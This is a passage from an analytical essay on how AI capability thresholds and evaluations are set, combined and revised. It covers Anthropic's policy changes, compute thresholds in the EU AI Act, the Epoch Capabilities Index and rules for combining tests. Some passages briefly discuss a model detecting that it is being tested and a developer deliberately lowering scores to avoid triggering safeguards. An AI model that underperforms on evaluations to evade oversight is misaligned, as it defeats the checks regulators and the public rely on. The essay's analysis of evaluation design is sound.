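The argument for the change is that the old wording missed the intended risk. If ordinary help with reading papers and writing code counts, nearly every capable model crosses the threshold, which then no longer identifies the models that would allow a new kind of attack. Anthropic could also cite an earlier version of its policy, which referred to helping a team of new PhD biologists approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons programme, so it did not invent the stricter reading for Mythos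 Preview. This is a good argument, and Anthropic strengthened it by admitting the problem publicly before changing the text, but any company whose model has just crossed a threshold could argue the same thing.

Outsiders who see only the current text cannot tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or lowered its standard. They also need the old versions and a log of the changes. Anthropic provides both, and for several versions it also publishes a redline, a copy that marks every change. It lists no redline for the October 2024 and February 2026 rewrites, so readers have to compare those versions themselves.

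A policy log can also miss changes to the cutoffs of individual tests. For example, in February Anthropic lowered the limit in its virology protocol trial from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, which made a warning harder to trigger. In April, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Under a rule based on the average alone, that score would have triggered a warning with the old limit but not with the new one. With only 12 participants, though, the difference between 4.3 and 4.5 could easily be chance.

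There are 18 possible critical failures, and any one would ruin the procedure. If each were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 4.5 would mean that 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6 percent, of protocols had none. At an average of 1.8, the share would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 percent. The old limit would thus have triggered a warning while almost every protocol was still useless, and the new one would trigger it only when about one in seven had no critical failure. Anthropic can fairly reply that even a perfect protocol leaves a great deal of difficult laboratory work, but the new limit still leaves a much smaller safety margin.

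A company could make such changes easier to judge by applying the old and new rules to the same models and publishing both results. Anthropic nearly did this for its threshold on new weapons when it said which models met the literal wording. But for the virology trial, its Mythos Preview card compares the result only with the new limit.

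## How a fixed cutoff drifts as the population of models changes

A saturated test stops working because harmless models begin to cross the cutoff. Clearance can also become less trustworthy if a larger share of the tested models are dangerous, even when the test's error rates stay the same.

Suppose a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of harmless ones. If 1,000 models take the test and 1 percent are dangerous, there are 10 dangerous models and 990 harmless ones. The test clears 1 of the dangerous models and 891 of the harmless ones, so about 0.1 percent of cleared models are dangerous. It flags 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so about 8 percent of flagged models are dangerous. Both shares change with the base rate, which is the share of all tested models that are dangerous:

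| Base rate | Dangerous share of flagged models | Dangerous share of cleared models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

If a company came to trust this test when the base rate was 1 percent, and the base rate then rose to 50 percent, the share of cleared models that should have failed would be about 90 times as high.

The calculation is simpler with odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of danger. With this test, a flag multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9 / 0.1) and clearance divides them by 9. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards once the odds reach 1 to 20. At base rates above about 31 percent, the odds stay above that level even after clearance, so the company should add safeguards whatever the result. Below about 0.6 percent, even a flag would not justify them. The test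 can change the company's decision only at base rates between those two.

Lowering the cutoff can compensate for a higher base rate, but it also fails more harmless models. Suppose the base rate is 50 percent and the company wants only 1 percent of cleared models to be dangerous. If the lower cutoff still clears half of the harmless models, it must catch all but about 1 in 200 of the dangerous ones.

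Nobody knows the real base rate, and it depends on which models one counts. A company that tests only its most capable model should assume a higher rate than a regulator that tests every new model. The rate probably rises as models improve, though better defences can lower it by making the same capability less dangerous. A company could at least publish the base rate it assumed when it cleared a model, so that others can judge a year later whether it still holds.

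### The same score from different abilities

A new kind of model can also change the error rates. Suppose half of the invented company's 100 laboratory questions require recalling a fact and half require several steps of reasoning. An older model answers 40 of the factual questions and 20 of the reasoning questions correctly. A newer model, trained to reason at length before it answers, gets 25 of the factual questions and 35 of the reasoning questions right. Both score 60, but the newer one may be much more useful to an amateur whose experiment has failed for an unfamiliar reason. If the company chose its cutoff by studying older models, it does not know what a score of 60 means for the newer kind.

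Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a single correct answer can come from sound reasoning, a memorised pattern, a search tool or coincidence, among other causes, and that an accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

In educational testing, part of this problem is called item drift, which means that a question becomes easier or harder relative to the rest of the test. For example, a question about quarantine probably became easier for pupils after 2020, even if they had learned nothing else about medicine.

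To detect drift, testers keep some questions the same from one year to the next. They estimate each question's difficulty separately for the old and new groups, setting each group's average ability to zero. If the new group is more able, every question should look easier by about the same amount. A question that moves by a different amount has drifted. Here is an invented example for AI models, on the difficulty scale used earlier to compare two models near a test's maximum:

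| Question | Difficulty for older models | Difficulty for newer models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 (a long calculation) | 1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Based on questions 1 to 4, the newer models appear to be one unit more able on average. Question 5 became easier by much more than that, perhaps because the newer models write out their working. Averaging all five questions would raise the estimated gain in ability to 1.3 units, so the testers leave question 5 out.

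Equating is the conversion of scores from one edition of a test to another. Matching the averages is enough if scores are equally spread out on both editions. If they are not, testers can use linear equating, which converts a score x on the old edition to

y = μ_new + (σ_new / σ_old) × (x − μ_old),

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If the same models average 50 with a standard deviation of 10 on the old edition, and 46 with a standard deviation of 12 on the new one, a cutoff of 60 becomes 46 + 1.2 × 10, or 58.

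These methods work less well for AI than for schools. An exam board has thousands of pupils, while an AI evaluator may have a few dozen models, many closely related. The methods also assume that most of the shared questions have not drifted. If training in reasoning makes half of them much easier, the evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone which half still measures the old ability. Equating only keeps scores comparable, so the company would need another study of outcomes, such as an uplift trial with the newer models, to learn whether a score of 60 still indicates the same danger.

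Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, faces this problem when it estimates how much computation went into training a model whose developer has not disclosed it. It compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. On models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

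### Counting models above a compute threshold

Legal thresholds on training compute show drift especially clearly, because researchers can estimate how many models are above and below them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Lawmakers used a fixed number to identify a group that keeps changing. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

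In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That order is no longer in force (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026), but California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

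Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They extrapolated the growth in total computing power and the way developers had divided it among models of different sizes. The figures for 2023 are observed, and the others are median forecasts:

| Year | Models above 10²⁵ by year's end | Models above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
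|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90 percent intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The forecast for 2024 was close to the 24 models Epoch AI had found above 10²⁵. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, plus another 22 it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The forecasts cover only models that are notable for reasons such as cost, popularity or performance, so the real totals may be higher. But some of these models are not on sale in the EU, so the Act does not apply to them.

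Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. It counts a model and all its later tuned versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

The leading models also now use far more training compute than the EU threshold. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 times the threshold amount, and Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 46 times. The threshold once covered only the few most advanced models, but it now also covers many that are well behind them.

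### Capability without more training compute

The threshold covers more ordinary models over time, but it may also miss more of the capable ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation required fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold.

Much of the recent progress has come after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. A threshold on total training compute counts both kinds of training equally, even though the later training may improve reasoning far more than the same amount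 of extra pre-training would.

Computation spent on answering questions does not count toward a training-compute threshold. Yet Ansari's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as roughly interchangeable with training computation on hard reasoning tasks. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller one would matter for a model near the threshold.

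Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a small model on a larger model's answers, often including its written reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distillation separates what a model can do in use from the original training run. Because OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are small, Epoch AI thinks they were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, but it puts the full-size o1 and o3 above that number.

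Whether a model crosses the threshold then depends on which computation regulators count. Suppose a small model is trained with 10²⁴ operations on the answers of a larger model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Its total is a tenth of the EU threshold if only its own training counts, and about three times the threshold if the larger model's training counts too. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design models that comply technically but defeat the definition's purpose.

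### Compute as a first filter

Compute has an advantage over any capability test, such as a laboratory quiz, because a developer knows the figure before the model exists. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins whether the run will exceed the compute threshold. A regulator can use that time to prepare.

A regulator can also check the figure in two ways. It can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or it can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two methods give very different answers, the regulator can ask why. Neither method requires access to the model, but both need honest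 records. Outsiders without those records are much less certain, as Epoch AI's 22 unresolved models show.

Supporters also point out that the threshold only determines which models get a closer look. High compute is expensive, so the burden falls mainly on companies that can afford it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

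This is a good defence against the complaint that the filter flags too many models, since a false alarm leads to paperwork and testing rather than a ban. It is a weaker defence when the filter misses dangerous models, because the Commission's power to add a model helps only if somebody notices that a small model is dangerous, and most of the closer testing starts after a model crosses the threshold. Ansari accepts compute as a useful first filter but argues that regulators also need ways to monitor and control how people use models after training.

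### Whether to raise the EU threshold

In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

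Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to a change. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. The amended text in force still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. California's law requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

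Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 25 have numerical compute estimates, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above the proposed threshold.

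Raising the cutoff tenfold would only delay the growth in the number of models above it by about two years. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models will be above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, about the same as the 77 above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. The same capability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower it. Limited staff and better defences are reasons to raise it. A regulator has to decide whether it wants to examine the newest capabilities or every model with a given capability. Raising the threshold serves the first aim, and may be right if the regulator could examine 24 models well but would examine 77 badly. However, it would also allow more small, efficient models to escape scrutiny.

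### Cutoffs that move with the field

A relative cutoff avoids repeated revisions by comparing each model with the leading models of the day. For example, a regulator could cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The steady number would help a regulator plan staffing, although the 90 percent interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35.

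The rule would depend heavily on the largest run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the cutoff would be 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then did a run ten times as large, the cutoff would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and another company's new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the cutoff on the overall trend among leading models to make it more stable.

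A relative cutoff can also be based directly on capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of companies that develop frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition can include a small model that a compute threshold would miss, but it excludes a specialised biology model with dangerous skills and poor general scores. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that gap and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could fill it.

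Under this approach, a model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. Suppose the cutoff is the previous year's best score, danger begins at 60 points on some scale, and the best models gain 20 points a year. When the best model scores 80, the cutoff is 60, so a model at 65 is in scope. A year later, the best model scores 100 and the cutoff is 80, so a new model at 65 is exempt. It is as capable as the earlier one, and if the danger comes from help with biological weapons, it may be just as dangerous.

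The number of models in scope also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that faster progress would leave more. If the best models gained only 2 points in a year, the cutoff would be 2 points below the best score. A long slowdown could eventually bring more models into scope, because competitors would have time to catch up.

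How much this drift matters depends on the risk. Relative cutoffs suit hacking better than biology, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older model could exploit, whereas a better model does not by itself protect people against a new virus. Relative cutoffs also suit a regulator who mainly wants early warning of new capabilities. For a danger that stays the same as models improve, the regulator needs a fixed limit on capability and must accept that more models will reach it every year.

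Safety grades can be relative too. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a system gives unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, grades most systems by comparing that rate with the rate of a reference built from openly available models. Only the top grade has an absolute limit. If the reference gave unacceptable answers 4 percent of the time, the grades would be:

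| Grade | Rule | Rate of unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 12% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 6–12% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 2–6% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Below 2% |
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Below 0.1% |

If MLCommons replaced the reference with safer models that failed 2 percent of the time, a system with a 5 percent failure rate would drop from Good to Fair without changing. That would encourage developers to keep up with the field. But if the new reference models were worse and failed 8 percent of the time, a system's failure rate could double from 5 to 10 percent and its grade would still be Good. A buyer who saw only the grade would not know that the system had become less safe.

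Keeping the same reference models when the prompts change makes grades easier to compare across editions. If the new prompts are harder, the reference models will probably fail more often too, so the grades partly adjust for the difference, much as questions shared between versions of an exam do. If MLCommons changed the prompts and the reference models at the same time, it would also need to run the old reference models on the new prompts. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a system's grade changed because of the system, the prompts or the new standard.

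## Combining several measures by a fixed rule

A company can depend less on any single cutoff if it tests a model in several ways and decides in advance how to combine the results. Schools also have to choose how to combine scores when they select pupils for gifted programmes. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman compare three families of rule, which they call "and", "or" and "mean". In tests of dangerous capability, an "and" rule flags a model only if it crosses the cutoff on every test. An "or" rule flags it if it crosses on any one test. A "mean" rule averages the scores and compares the average with one cutoff.

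Restating a rule for flagging a model as a rule for clearing it swaps "and" with "or". A company that clears a model only if all its scores are satisfactory is using the any-one rule, because one unsatisfactory score is enough to flag the model.

### Matching the rule to the danger

The any-one rule suits capabilities that can substitute for each other. An intruder can get into a network with a deceptive email or through a flaw in the software, and Anterola and colleagues treat these as alternative routes in their model of cyberattacks. An AI model that is good at either is a concern, even if it is bad at the other.

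The all-must-cross rule, which flags a model only if it crosses every threshold, suits attacks in which the attacker needs help with every step. If an attack requires planning, growing a virus and spreading it, a model that can help only with planning will not enable an amateur to carry it out. But a trained virologist who needs help only with planning could get it from a model that this rule clears. A company that uses the rule should therefore say which skills it assumes attackers lack, and require a model to cross only the thresholds for those skills.

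Many threats combine both patterns. If there are two ways to obtain a virus, the company could flag a model that crosses the threshold for planning and the threshold for at least one of the two ways.

Averaging instead assumes that, with equal weights, a point gained on one test always makes up for a point lost on another. *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this "perfect (and constant) substitutability". The assumption is reasonable for three sets of similar hacking challenges, where averaging mainly reduces noise. It makes little sense for hacking and virology, because being bad at hacking doesn't make a model less useful for growing a virus.

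Licensing bodies usually require candidates to meet all of several criteria, according to Western Michigan University's *A Checklist for Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*. Earlier work by Einhorn, cited in Ogilvie's *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (1978), holds that such a rule is more appropriate when wrongly accepting somebody has serious consequences. For an AI company, the equivalent mistake is clearing a dangerous model, so the same reasoning favours requiring every safety score to be satisfactory.

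*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing an AI system only if the lowest of its five scores reaches a threshold set for the country and type of use. The scores run from 0 to 100 and cover risk, alignment, harm to third parties, human control and auditability. A system scoring 92, 88, 90, 85 and 58 would fail a threshold of 60 despite averaging 82.6. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. The paper defines two of the scores as amounts of harm, so a regulator would have to reverse them before applying the threshold.

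### Five indicators

Suppose a company has five tests for the same danger. Each flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The number of harmless models that cross on at least k tests follows the binomial formula,

P(at least k) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5−j), summed from j = k to 5,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of five. For dangerous models, 0.1 and 0.9 change places.

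| Rule for flagging a model | False alarms | Dangerous models detected |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 41% | over 99.99% |
| At least two | 8% | 99.95% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

A rule that flags a model for crossing any one of the five thresholds misses almost no dangerous models but also flags four in ten harmless ones. Requiring all five crossings almost eliminates false alarms but misses 41 percent of dangerous models. Requiring at least two produces slightly fewer false alarms than a single test and misses only about 1 dangerous model in 2,000.

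The best number of crossings to require depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad and the company tests one dangerous model and one safe one, requiring at least two crossings out of five is best. The expected loss, counting a false alarm as 1, is then 0.09, compared with 0.18 for at least three crossings, 0.41 for at least one, 8.2 for all five, and 2.1 for a single test. If the two errors are equally bad, requiring at least three crossings is best.

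Counting how many scores pass the cutoff discards information, because a score just over the cutoff counts as much as a perfect one. If scores on each test follow bell curves, averaging the five scores and putting the cutoff halfway between the two groups would reduce both error rates to about 0.2 percent. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* summarises a similar result from hiring. Composite scores often preserve more information, but testing candidates in stages can cost less because only those who pass the early stages take the expensive tests.

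An AI company could save money in the same way by running an uplift trial only on models that cross the cutoff on a cheap written test. If each test has the error rates above and the company flags only models that cross both cutoffs, it detects 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of dangerous models. To miss fewer, it could lower the first cutoff until the written test flags 99 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones. Together the two tests would then flag 89 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones, but the company would have to run far more trials.

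### Indicators that share errors

Real tests of one model are not independent. The same engineers usually run them with the same harness, and a model that detects one test may detect them all. Five written biology tests may also all fail to measure the same thing, such as whether a novice can follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

Suppose that half the time all five tests give the same result, right or wrong, and half the time they are independent as before. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.5:

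| Rule for flagging a model | False alarms | Dangerous models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 25% | 95% |
| At least two | 9% | 95% |
| At least three | 5% | 95% |
| All five | 5% | 75% |

The "at least two" rule now misses 5 percent of dangerous models, about a hundred times as many as it would if the tests were independent. Requiring a different number of crossings can't bring the figure below 5 percent, because in half of cases, if one test is wrong, all five are.

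Averaging has the same limit. By the rule of thumb for related questions, five tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent tests, and a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than two. A company therefore gains more from adding one test of a different kind, such as a trial with people, than from adding several more sets of questions.

Correlation between the tests' errors is a problem. It means that among equally dangerous models, one that looks harmless on the first test tends to look harmless on the others. A high correlation between scores is not a problem in itself, because more capable models do better on most tests and a company wants to detect that shared improvement. To measure the correlation between errors, the company would need models whose danger it had established by other means, and it has very few.

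### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model's general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. It does this because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a plain average would favor models tested only on easy ones.

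A model's expected score on a benchmark follows the formula used earlier for single tasks, with a slope added:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. With a capability half a unit above the difficulty, a model scores 62 percent if the slope is 1 and 82 percent if it is 3. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, while one that mixes easy and hard tasks has a gentle one.

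Overlapping benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, model C only on a hard one, and model B on both. In this example, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0.

1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
2. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2.
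3. Model B scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3.
4. Model C scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 3.

Model C is therefore three units ahead of model A. Real scores never fit together so neatly, so Ho and colleagues use a computer to find the values that best fit all the scores at once. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

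The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, reports that the published index instead uses two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the WinoGrande scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. If the index uses that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit on the WinoGrande scale is about 24 points on the index.

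The index summarises the data well for such a simple model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. It also accounts for 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), although METR measures those on a separate set of tasks.

The estimates are still uncertain. To get an error bar, the researchers change one model's estimated capability until the overall fit becomes 5 percent worse. The error bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it is not a 95 percent confidence interval. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress, so their exact order means little. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

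The speed of progress is easier to estimate than the position of one model. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When the researchers repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median rate was 0.54, and 95 percent of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

A company or regulator could put a cutoff directly on the index, for example by requiring extra tests for every model above 155. That would be a better first filter than training compute because the index depends on what a model can do, but it is just as general. Its 38 benchmarks include one hacking test and no test of practical virology. A cutoff of 155 would also apply only to this index. To repeat its analysis on other scales, *Frontier Lag* has to convert its cutoff for a gap in capability by matching percentiles, which gives 94.7 points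 on Chatbot Arena's scale and 5.0 on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Cutoffs on the rate of progress

An index can also support a threshold on how fast models improve. Anterola and colleagues propose one for automated AI research, where the worry is that AI will speed up its own development. They measure a company's rate of progress as

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old),

where C is a model's score on the index and t its release date. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. If its previous best model is more recent than that, the company goes back to an earlier one.

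The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because if it moved with the trend, progress could accelerate for years without reaching five times the recent rate.

The paper applies the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of 43.6 points a year. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of 5. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, would raise the ratio to 3.29.

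Small errors in the scores matter a great deal over such short periods. Suppose each of the four scores has a standard error of two points. The standard error of each 16-point gain is then 2.8 points, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.6 to 4.3. The result would be good evidence that Anthropic had not reached five times its baseline, but weak evidence that it had doubled it. (The three-month minimum helps, because the same error in the scores produces a larger error in the rate when the models are closer together.)

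Anthropic's own threshold requires progress to be only twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two years of such gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

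Anterola and colleagues argue that the two thresholds can be equivalent. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months of progress, and twice the normal rate for a year gives two years, so each adds an extra year of progress. But they are equivalent only if the fivefold rate lasts exactly three months. If a company's models are a year apart, it needs five years of normal progress between them to cross the proposed threshold but only two to meet the first part of Anthropic's. A company that tripled its rate for a year would gain two extra years of progress without crossing the proposed threshold.

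The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Reasoning models explain at least some of the speedup, and Ho and colleagues consider them the likely reason for unexpectedly fast progress after September 2024. A company that used the earlier rate as its baseline would be close to a doubling without any automation of research, while one that used the later rate would need to reach about 1.4 units a year to double it.

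An index is also not a reliable way to tell whether the pace of progress has recently doubled. In simulations with moderate noise, the method of Ho and colleagues detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up together. But when the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the conditions. If there were a 10 percent chance that the pace had doubled, and the method never missed a doubling, a reported acceleration would raise that chance only to about 23 percent. The researchers recommend using the method to decide when to investigate further.

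No index can show by itself that AI caused faster progress, since a company may have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computation also jumped, and whether scores on AI research tasks rose unusually fast. They add that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because defences against misuse would have less time to adapt. That is a good argument for a threshold on speed, but a threshold that can be crossed for reasons other than automation is a poor measure of automation.

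Nobody has decided whether a threshold has been met using an index alone. Anthropic computed its scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's published figures, and it weighed them alongside staff impressions. When it declared in November that the threshold had been met, it relied partly on expectations about future models. Its definition allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. The threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues is purely retrospective, and a new model's score cannot include the help that the model will give to later research.

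### What a composite can hide

An average can hide a dangerous strength. A model that scores 95 on virology and 30 on each of four other tests averages 43, so it would fall below a cutoff of 60 and be cleared. A model that scores 62 on all five would be flagged, although it may be less dangerous. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, makes this worse because it penalises uneven scores, giving the first model only 38. It suits tasks that require every skill, where one weak skill should lower the result sharply, and safety indexes, where good scores should not hide a terrible one.

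The Epoch index also hides strengths of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They cite an earlier analysis in which two factors, general ability and "Claudiness" (strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics), explained most of the variation between models. If the danger lies in coding, the general score will understate it for models with this profile. A company can guard against this by keeping a separate cutoff for each dangerous skill alongside the composite.

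Weights can be arbitrary even when nobody chooses them. Suppose a model scores 80 on a hacking benchmark and 40 on a biology benchmark, for an average of 60. If the hacking benchmark's owner splits it into two equally hard halves, the model scores 80, 80 and 40, and its average rises to 67. The split alone would push the model over a cutoff of 65. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, which uses overall benchmark scores, so splitting a benchmark in two effectively doubles its weight. Using results on individual questions would help, but many developers don't publish them.

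Adding a test can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average of two | New test | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 53 |
| B | 60 | 56 | 58 | 55 | 57 |

Model A is ahead before the addition and behind afterwards. With a cutoff of 55, it would also go from crossing the threshold to being cleared, although the model itself has not changed. The index's owner cannot avoid this by leaving the index alone, because it has to add tests as the old ones saturate. A method that estimates difficulty prevents a harder test from lowering every model's score, but it cannot prevent a new kind of test from favouring some models over others.

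The owners of an index also change its scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 53 on a later one. A rule requiring safeguards at 55 would have applied to Astra under the first version but not the later one. A law or company policy that uses such an index should therefore name the version, and somebody has to work out the equivalent cutoff whenever the version changes.

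Epoch AI makes such changes less abrupt by fixing two models as reference points. But other models' scores can still change when new results arrive, and the further a model is from the two reference points, the more any error in the distance between those two affects its score.

### Whether composites are harder to game

A composite score offers some protection against a company gaming a single test. If the company lowers its model's score by 20 points on one of ten equally weighted tests, the average falls by only two points. Under the any-one rule, the company has to lower every score that crosses its cutoff until it is back below. The all-must-cross rule makes gaming easier than it is with a single test, because the company can choose the test that is easiest to fail.

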